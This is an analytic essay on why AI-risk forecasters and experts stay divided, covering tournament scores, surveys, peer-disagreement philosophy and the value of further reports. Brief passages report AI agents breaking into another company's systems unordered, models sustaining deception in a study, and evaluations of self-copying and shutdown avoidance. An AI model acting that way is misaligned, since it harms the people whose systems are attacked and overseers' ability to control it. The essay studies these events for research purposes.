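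People who start from the same estimate can also diverge because they differ in how much they trust long theoretical arguments. Suppose that two readers both put the risk at 5% and find the same argument for concern compelling. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that such a compelling argument would exist if the danger were real and a 10% chance that it would exist if the danger were not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the estimate to 32%. The second thinks that clever people can make a compelling case for almost any dramatic prediction, and puts the same two chances at 90% and 80%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises the estimate to only 5.6%. In Aumann's terms, the two never shared a prior, because they disagreed from the start about how often such arguments mislead.

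More arguments of the same kind would do little to persuade the second reader, who would doubt them for the same reason. This fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found about the sceptics of 2023, who were typically unmoved by theory but open to being persuaded by real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

The length of the arguments is a less likely explanation. In the podcast interviews, pessimistic conclusions of all kinds about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 54% for the average pessimistic argument and 56% for the average optimistic one. Sceptics must be objecting to something else, perhaps how far the steps go beyond anything people have observed.

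### Selection into groups and trust in colleagues

Organisers recruited the two groups of 2023 for their high or low estimates. The groups differed in their friends, training and reading as well as their views on AI, so comparing them can't show which of these differences produced the gap in their estimates. People who think the danger is negligible are also unlikely to spend years studying it, so specialists in AI risk would probably be more worried than other people whether or not the danger was real.

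Once people belong to such a group, they learn from each other. Participants in the 2023 discussion expected to learn a lot if peers they trusted changed their minds, though Rosenberg and colleagues have not ruled out that some would simply want to fit in.

Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it is easy to count the same evidence many times. Suppose that someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% has ten worried colleagues and gives each one's opinion a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the colleagues reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to about 58, and the person's estimate should rise to 75%. If all ten are relying on the same essay, together they provide little more evidence than one of them would, and the estimate should rise only to about 7%. Most real groups lie between these cases. The same error could make sceptics too confident that the risk is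 tiny, since many of them have also worked together and seen each other's forecasts.

Each group can see its own view as well supported. Concerned researchers see that the people who have studied the subject longest are worried, while superforecasters see that the people with the best forecasting records are not. Exchanging arguments about AI does not address this difference, because it is about whose judgement to trust.

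### Whether informed peers should move towards each other

Philosophers disagree about how a reasonable person should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally informed and capable, reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen and Adam Elga argued in 2007 for moving a long way towards the peer's view. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often in the past, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. He argues that each should become much less confident and think the two answers about equally likely to be right. Neither can reasonably dismiss the other's answer just by pointing to the disputed calculation.

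Elga defended a similar rule by asking what would happen without it. If you could favour your own answer whenever you disagreed with a peer, after enough disagreements you would conclude, without checking any of the answers, that you had been right more often than they had.

Thomas Kelly replied that this treats good and bad reasoning alike. If one friend has added up the bill correctly and the other has made a mistake, the evidence supports the first friend's answer, and that friend has a better reason to keep it. In his later work, Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion is itself some evidence. But in his view, people should combine it with the original evidence, and how far they should change their minds depends partly on what the original evidence actually supports.

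If the two groups of forecasters were peers, Christensen and Elga's view implies that both moved much too little. How far they should have moved depends on the method of averaging. Averaging 20% and 0.12% as probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging them in log-odds gives 1.7%. The sceptics would have to move much further under the first method and the concerned group under the second, so even people who agreed to compromise would have to argue about which method to use.

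Under Kelly's view, one group can be reasonable even if the two remain deadlocked. The group that weighed the evidence correctly may be entitled to stay close to its original estimate (0.12% for the sceptics), and the other should move a long way. But each group believes it is the one that reasoned well, and Kelly's view gives them no independent way to check. Carlsmith came closer to Kelly's approach when he moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

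How much weight each group should give the other's view depends largely on whether they are peers. Elga thought that on tangled questions such as abortion, opponents usually disagree about so many related matters that neither has to regard the other as equally reliable. The AI forecasters also disagree about much besides the final number, including how quickly the world changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone. But if these disagreements were enough to disqualify an opponent, people would have least reason to listen to those who differ from them most. Christensen would want an opponent's reliability judged on grounds that don't depend on the dispute. By that standard the tournament's two groups look roughly equal, because their short-range forecasts were about equally accurate overall. The experts could still claim to know more about the subject, and the superforecasters could point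 to longer forecasting records on other questions.

When forecasters move towards their peers' views, their estimates also become less informative as a group. The biology expert who went along with teammates' forecasts on AI in the tournament may have made a sensible choice, but the resulting number added no independent judgement to the median. Forecasters could avoid this problem by reporting two probabilities, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that also takes account of what other people think. Researchers could then tell whether a discussion had changed how people weighed the arguments or only how far they deferred to each other.

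## Whether events change estimates more than arguments do

Events might bring two groups of forecasters closer to agreement where argument has failed, because some of their predictions can now be checked. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the first of the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament. By then, 38 of the 172 short-range questions had known outcomes, on subjects including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green technology.

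### The first 38 results

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved. Three of the results are on tests of language models (competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and reading comprehension). The fourth is the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

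| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better every time, but the results surprised them too. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which has a maximum penalty of 1, the superforecasters would receive a penalty of 0.95 for the olympiad result and the experts 0.84.

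Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

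The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so accuracy did depend on knowledge or skill. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules are hard to beat on such questions.

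The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. However, the accuracy score combines questions on topics as different as hydrogen prices and mathematics tests, so it could hide a link between understanding AI and worrying about it. A separate score for AI would be very noisy because only a handful of AI questions have been resolved.

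### Why faster progress leaves the dispute open

An observer might reasonably ignore the hydrogen forecasts and give the experts credit for their AI forecasts. Suppose that in 2022 this observer thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI, and averaged their final median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 (3% and 0.38%) to get 1.7%. If the four AI results were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply to about 65, so the observer should now trust the experts almost completely and raise the estimate to just under 3%.

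But the results are not independent, since one general improvement in language models probably caused all of them. If the observer treats them as a single surprise and favours the experts by 3 to 1, the estimate rises only to 2.3%. Even that rise is justified only if the people who foresaw higher test scores also know more about whether AI will kill everyone.

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction stayed low even when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, so their low estimates didn't depend mainly on expecting slow progress. A superforecaster can admit to having badly misjudged AI's progress on the mathematics olympiad and still keep nearly the same estimate of extinction.

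A second set of results supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom the website AI Digest had recruited through its newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research (1.1, against a result of 1.13) and on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against 40.7%). Their median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low, and their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion.

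This record looks much better than the tournament's, but the task was easier. These people were forecasting about a year ahead, when rapid improvement was already visible, while the tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about how much the tests reveal. One might think a system with a very high score is close to replacing researchers, while the other might think real research is far messier than any test.

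The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would be a worse miss for the superforecasters than the olympiad was, but it would not show how AGI will affect people.

### Surveys that ask the same question again

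To find out whether events change estimates, researchers have to ask the same question more than once. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace's project AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Members of this panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons.

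| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) | No |
| AI Impacts: median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (2023) | 10% (December 2024) | No |
| Panel's experts: size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 7.86 (mid-2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) | Yes |
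| Panel's superforecasters: the same | 7.50 (mid-2025) | 7.89 (spring 2026) | Yes |

The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that events change timelines. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the date by which all tasks could be automated came forward by only two years between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059. It then came forward by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. No report or debate in this field has had a comparable effect on so many researchers. But the wording of the question matters more than any of these events. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks.

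The doubling of the median catastrophe estimate, from 5% to 10%, makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. In log-odds the median rose by 0.75, about as much as the AI experts' median had fallen during the tournament. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, or 0.15 in log-odds. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents in a hundred change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2024, with three versions of the question combined, 51% did. One version had already produced a median of 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

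The respondents also changed between surveys. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in 2024 and about 10% replied, so some of the increase could have come from a slightly more worried group choosing to reply. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

There is little sign that researchers were converging. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the 2024 answers, so the middle half of respondents spanned 3.5 units of log-odds. They were just as divided on policy. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, according to Portfolio.

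### Closer on speed, unmeasured on catastrophe

The institute's panel gives better evidence about change because the institute questions the same people repeatedly. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from its first survey that used a scale by the writer and statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20.

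Both groups moved in the same direction, but the superforecasters moved further, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This is close to what someone who trusts events over arguments would predict. The panel is a series of surveys, with no long debate between the two groups. Its organisers did not choose people for extreme answers, so regression to the mean is less of a worry than in the 2023 discussion. Still, the change is modest, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. So many people moving in opposite directions suggests that individual answers are very noisy.

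On several questions about the speed of AI progress, the panel's superforecasters now expect milestones as early as the experts do, or earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. For AGI, assuming it arrives this century, the medians were 2047 and 2050. In 2022, the superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did. The comparison with 2022 is rough because the panel has different members and includes economists and policy researchers among its experts, and the institute had not asked its AGI question before. But it makes slow timelines an even less likely explanation for superforecasters' low estimates of risk.

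None of this measures a change in anyone's estimate of catastrophe. A society-wide impact as large as electricity's could be very good or very bad. About 70% of the superforecasters on the panel expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Two groups could agree completely about how fast AI will advance and how much it will transform society, and still disagree as much as before about whether it will kill people.

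The panel first answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the tournament's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but gives separate estimates for two scenarios. The median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

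Experts therefore expect events to change their minds. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two futures equally likely would now put the risk at 6%. Faster progress would raise this estimate to 10%, an increase of 0.55 in log-odds, nearly twice the change in the concerned group's median over eight weeks of discussion. Slower progress would lower it to 2%, a decrease of 1.14. But both groups would see the same progress, and if it led superforecasters to multiply their estimates by the same factor, the ratio between the two groups' estimates would not change.

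These estimates are lower than the tournament's, probably more because different people answered than because experts changed their minds. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe at 12%. Even for rapid progress, the panel's experts gave a slightly lower figure of 10%, after four years in which AI improved faster than most participants had predicted. The tournament's experts came disproportionately from circles where concern about AI is common, while the panel draws on a wider range of professions.

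In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, which Carlsmith and Soares had also argued about in 2021. Some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. The superforecasters were if anything more pessimistic than the experts about these smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the experts gave 62%.

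The institute does not appear to have asked the participants in the tournament or the 2023 discussion for new estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Until it does, nobody can say whether the gap between 20% and 0.12% has changed.

A few individual forecasters publish regular updates, but these too mostly concern dates. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, followed several of them and found that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. In August 2026 their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. They clearly revise their dates in both directions in response to evidence. FutureSearch adds that most famous people in AI never give precise forecasts, or never revise them, so nobody can track how their views change.

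### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The most important crux from the 2023 discussion was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would change the median sceptic's estimate. As of early October 2026, no evaluator appears to have announced that a model can do all three, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

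The nearest formal step came from OpenAI, which during 2025 raised its own rating for "model autonomy", a category that includes self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, from low to medium on a four-level scale. The forecasters whose answers Epoch AI analysed had given this a 65% chance. A medium rating from the model's own developer is much weaker evidence than the sceptics had asked for, and it would not settle the crux.

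Real incidents have also outpaced the formal tests. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems while trying to solve a problem. The sceptics of 2023 had wanted to see whether AI systems would actually seek power, and an attack that nobody ordered is at least relevant to that. But breaking into computers is only one part of surviving and spreading without human help. A sceptic could also point out that people discovered the attack and humanity was never in danger, and a concerned person could reply that more capable agents might not be discovered in time. The crux was worded as an evaluator's finding partly so that both sides would have to accept the same answer, whereas they can disagree about what an incident shows.

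For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Recent statements point in the opposite direction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would reach 5%. The institute's published summary of its 2026 survey gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so it does not show how close superforecasters are to 5%.

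The 2023 groups also disagreed widely about whether the United States would require testing before release. The panel's experts and superforecasters now agree on a related question. Both give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. Such measures could lower concerned participants' estimates, as political attention did in 2023, even as the incidents raise them.

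### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

The institute finished its survey on catastrophe on 10 June, before the most serious incidents of the summer. The AI Impacts survey came out in September, after those incidents, but its respondents had answered in December 2024. Neither survey can show how respondents reacted to the incidents, though the June answers would make a good baseline if the institute put the same questions to the same people again.

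People who work on AI have instead made a series of alarming statements. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

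These statements describe how worried people are now but give no earlier figure for comparison. Hubinger may have held the same view for years and spoken up because a colleague had resigned. Christiano's "now" implies that he changed his mind, but the report gives no number for his view before or after. People who have become more frightened also have a reason to announce it, while a sceptic who read about the same incidents and kept an estimate of 0.1% has none. None of these reports names a sceptic who raised their estimate because of what the agents did.

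The one poll taken after the incidents has the same limitation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 30% found it highly plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Playtech mentions no earlier round of the poll, so the answers might have been much the same before the summer.

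## What persistent disagreement implies for the value of another report

Months of argument have barely moved informed people's estimates of AI catastrophe, and a funder who is asked to pay for another long report might reason as follows:

1. Argument synthesis is worth paying for because it narrows disagreement.
2. The exercises so far have narrowed it very little.
3. The next one will resemble them.
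4. So another report is worth little.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject at least one of them.

### Whether the purpose is to narrow disagreement

The people who ran the exercises had other purposes too. Before the 2022 tournament, its organisers set out their plans in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, whose subtitle lists better forecasts, questions, explanations and policies. It does not mention agreement, although the organisers expected the groups to converge. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings and workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely say what probability they start from. He wanted a reference set of numbers so that people could say whether they were more or less worried than the experts and explain why. He compared this with the surveys that have recorded professional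 forecasters' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s, which serve their purpose even when the forecasters disagree.

Convergence is also a poor goal in itself, because groups can agree on a mistake. Both groups in the tournament, for example, badly underestimated AI's progress on the mathematics olympiad. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe how estimates could narrow without anyone learning anything. If a second tournament again paid people to predict one another's answers, participants could start from the first tournament's published medians and adjust them slightly. Their answers would be close together, and a funder who judged the exercise by how closely the forecasts agreed would call it a success.

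A synthesis can also help by exposing mistakes. One scholar quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that their own team's choice of analysis had partly caused a drastic contradiction with a rival model. Mistakes in popular summaries may matter more, since most people never read the original studies. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* in its newsletter, which it advertises as having more than 500,000 subscribers. The article gives the tournament's forecasts of 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI, then reports that "both groups" thought powerful AI about 90% likely by 2100. The 90% forecast came from the 2023 discussion, not the tournament. A reference work that keeps the two studies separate helps newcomers, even if it doesn't change any forecaster's estimate.

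A synthesis may also show which argument has failed to get across. The two groups of 2023 summarised each other's arguments well, but a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned view left out the first item on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Some participants described the point clearly elsewhere, and the first item on a list isn't necessarily the most important. Still, the next writer can learn from the omission what to explain better.

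A critic can reply that such products are worth something only if somebody uses them, and there is little evidence that anyone has. Open Philanthropy praised the tournament report as a challenge to its views, but its announcement did not name a grant that the report had changed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had not yet seen decision-makers use forecasts from people who don't explain their reasoning coherently. He thought a policymaker would find it easier to rely on analysts who describe how something might happen than on an unexplained number from strangers. This partly supports synthesis, because a report supplies the explanation. But so far the exercises have most clearly influenced decisions about research. The stalemate in the tournament led its organisers to set up the 2023 discussion, which gave them a list of further projects.

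### How much the exercises have tested

The exercises narrowed disagreement very little. Measured in log-odds, the gap between medians shrank by less than a fifth in both the tournament and the 2023 discussion, and the arguments may not have caused even that. But none of the exercises gave a full report to some people, withheld it from others, and compared how their estimates changed, which is the experiment a funder of reports would most want. The case against another report rests on debates among committed forecasters, which most readers of a report are not.

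The groups were also small. If a thorough synthesis would substantially change the minds of one in ten settled sceptics, a group of 11 would have a 31% chance of including no such person, and one person's change of mind would barely move the group's median. A funder whose report will reach a hundred officials might still be satisfied with a success rate of one in ten.

Karger sees no evidence that the 2023 participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours, which is a fair answer to the claim that they needed more time. Anyone who expects a longer exercise to succeed needs a reason other than the failure of the shorter ones.

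A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary went further and treated the stalemate as evidence about AI. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. The commenter also suspected that the concerned side has more to lose by changing its mind. Its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster gives up little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

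How much we can learn from the stalemate depends on how likely these sceptics were to shift their views if the argument was good. Suppose that 70% of them would have shifted for a good argument and 5% for a bad one. Each sceptic who didn't shift would then be evidence that the argument was bad, by a ratio of 95 to 30, or about 3 to 1. If only 20% would have shifted for a good argument, the ratio would be 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. The weaker ratio is probably nearer the truth, because the sceptics of 2023 had already been through the tournament without being persuaded. Their 11 verdicts were also not independent of one another.

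A similar problem affects the more encouraging figures from other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about a third of the scholars reported some change of belief. Its sample was 29 people from 13 projects, out of 87 contacted, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. People who quit in frustration probably changed their minds less often, so the true share may be lower.

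### Why the next report need not be average

Even if past reports accomplished little on average, the next one could be worth much more or much less than that average. Suppose that ten reports were worth $10 million in total to the people who used them, or $1 million each on average. If the first was worth $7 million and the tenth $100,000, an eleventh of the same kind will probably be worth less than $100,000, because the first report on a subject gathers the main arguments and later ones mostly repeat them. A funder can therefore believe that Carlsmith's report was worth many times its cost and still refuse to pay for another like it.

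The value of another report depends on what new evidence it adds and whether it reaches people unfamiliar with the arguments. Carlsmith's first reviewers had no scored forecasts of AI progress and no real cases of AI agents attacking another company's systems. Nobody has gone through his six premises one by one, as the reviewers did, to assess how such evidence bears on each. There are also new readers to reach, and at Harvard the people who had heard least about the arguments changed their estimates most. But new readers don't need a new report if a good one already exists. Updating an old report, or sending it to fifty well-chosen people, may provide most of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

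The next exercise could also use a different format. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested using fewer participants who work especially well together, giving them teams of researchers, and having them meet in person over a longer period. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, AI helped psychologists on opposing sides of a dispute about how much members of a minority stand out. The more the next exercise differs from the last two, the less we can predict about it from their results.

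This defence is too easy if organisers can use it after every failure. They could guard against that by saying beforehand how much narrowing they expect, and on which measure. The institute gives a reason to keep those expectations modest, which is that when people disagree a lot, no single question can be expected to reduce their disagreement much. If such a question existed, they would already disagree less. The same is largely true of arguments that both sides have known for years.

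### What a report is worth to someone with a decision to make

A funder can set aside the general merits of synthesis and ask what one particular report would change:

decision value = (chance that the work changes a decision × gain from the change) − cost

For a yes-or-no decision, a change of belief matters only if it crosses a threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a measure is worth its cost:

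threshold = cost of the measure ÷ (loss from a catastrophe × share of the risk that the measure removes)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe counts as a loss of $1 trillion and that a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $50 million, it is worth the money when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%. If it costs $5 billion, that threshold rises to 5%.

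| Person | Threshold | Before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 0.12% | 1% | Approves both times |
| Concerned forecaster | 0.05% | 25% | 20% | Approves both times |
| Sceptic | 5% | 0.12% | 1% | Rejects both times |
| Concerned forecaster | 5% | 25% | 20% | Approves both times |
| Funder | 5% | 4% | 6% | Switches from rejecting to approving |

The sceptic and the concerned forecaster already agree about the cheap measure, so settling their dispute would not change the decision on it. On the expensive measure, the sceptic's change of mind is about five times as large as the funder's in log-odds (2.1 against 0.4), but only the funder's changes the decision. A trillion dollars is far too low a value for the loss of everyone alive. A higher figure would lower both thresholds, and the two sides would then agree about more measures.

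Rosenberg and colleagues quote one sceptic in the 2023 discussion who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another who thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The second remark is right about measures that are justified at a risk below 1%, but wrong about those justified only at 5% or more, such as a very costly restriction on AI development. These remarks may not be representative of all 11 sceptics, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose them to show that sceptics took the risk seriously.

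If 6% is the right estimate, the $5 billion measure has an expected benefit of $6 billion, so the funder gains $1 billion by approving it. A report with a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading the funder to do so has an expected benefit of $1 million, or $500,000 after subtracting the $500,000 it costs. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the report loses $400,000. And if 4% was right all along, a report that persuades the funder to approve the measure does $1 billion of harm. A report that was as likely to mislead the funder as to correct them would be worth nothing even if it were free, so a record of persuading people is a poor measure of a report's value.

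A small change in a risk estimate can matter even if it doesn't cross a threshold for action. A funder who spends in proportion to the risk would spend about eight times as much after raising their estimate from 0.12% to 1%. Funders dividing a budget often face this kind of decision, while a government deciding whether to ban something usually doesn't.

The threshold also depends on the share of the risk that a measure would remove, which the forecasting exercises mostly neglected. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain why this share matters. If everyone were certain that humanity would deflect any dangerous asteroid, forecasters would put the risk of extinction from an impact near zero. People would still need to prepare to deflect one, because the forecast assumes that they will. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low estimate of AI catastrophe because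 they expect others to do safety work. A report on how well particular measures work could change more decisions than another report on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Other uses of the same effort

A new report could examine one disputed premise instead of covering the whole subject again. The best candidate is whether humanity would recover from a disaster that costs more than a trillion dollars. If the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report adopted his probability that such a disaster would disempower humanity, and changed nothing else, the product of their medians would rise from about 0.2% to about 1.7%. Earlier timelines alone could not raise it nearly as much. A study of recovery could compare how governments responded to pandemics, industrial accidents and the AI incidents of 2026, and historians of disaster who know little about AI could contribute. The study might still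 persuade few people, since many hold their beliefs about recovery together with others about how AI develops.

An analyst can also rework numbers that others have supplied. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry to the Future Fund's contest, Bates focused on how uncertain each input to such a calculation is. Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and argued that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. If the fund had accepted 1.6% as the answer to its own question, its estimate would have fallen far enough for the largest prize. However, a statement about where the risk probably lies can mislead someone who has to make a decision. A person who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise thinks it is 30%, believes the risk is probably tiny but should plan for the average of about 3.1%.

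Better forecasting questions cost less than a long report. The best one from 2023 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, but the Forecasting Research Institute also wants to look for "red and green flags", events that one side thinks very unlikely but that would greatly change its view. A list of such events would let each side say in advance what would change its mind. The questions have to be precise, which can make them trivial. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96% probability that machines will match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but consider it almost useless for policy, because the question defines intelligence by performance in university examinations.

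Experiments and evaluations are the most direct way to reach sceptics who distrust theory, but they cost more than asking questions, and each covers only part of the problem. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two examples. In one study, AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That result doesn't show when a model would begin to deceive anyone or how society would respond. In another, models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulations represented a world with two rival powers, as in about 1960, and could not show how far today's leaders would follow a machine's advice.

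No experiment can stage an AI catastrophe, so somebody has to argue from such results to the risk of one. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why a count of deaths can't replace that argument. Very few people have died because of AI, so a trend line based on those deaths would probably give a minute chance of extinction, and it would describe today's systems when the worry is about future ones. Synthesis is therefore still needed when there are new observations to interpret, and a good one can help researchers choose which observation to make next. For people who have followed the debate for years, though, another general report without new evidence looks like the weakest of these options.

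### Deciding without an agreed probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to use in public policy at all. If they are right, refining the estimates for that use is a waste of effort, and so is any report written mainly to do so. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Astronomers combine the first two to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use physics to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. AI catastrophe has neither a comparable set of past cases nor such a theory, so forecasters can only ask people to trust their judgement.

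A forecaster's record can't show that that judgement is sound, because a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers barely affects the record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably with the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion with the quadratic one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

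Their conclusion is narrower than it may appear, because they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. That would include private funders, who paid for most of the exercises. They also want forecasters to publish their reasoning, and they praise the tournament report for doing so. In their view, a synthesis that explains the arguments is more useful to a government than one that tries to improve the probability estimate.

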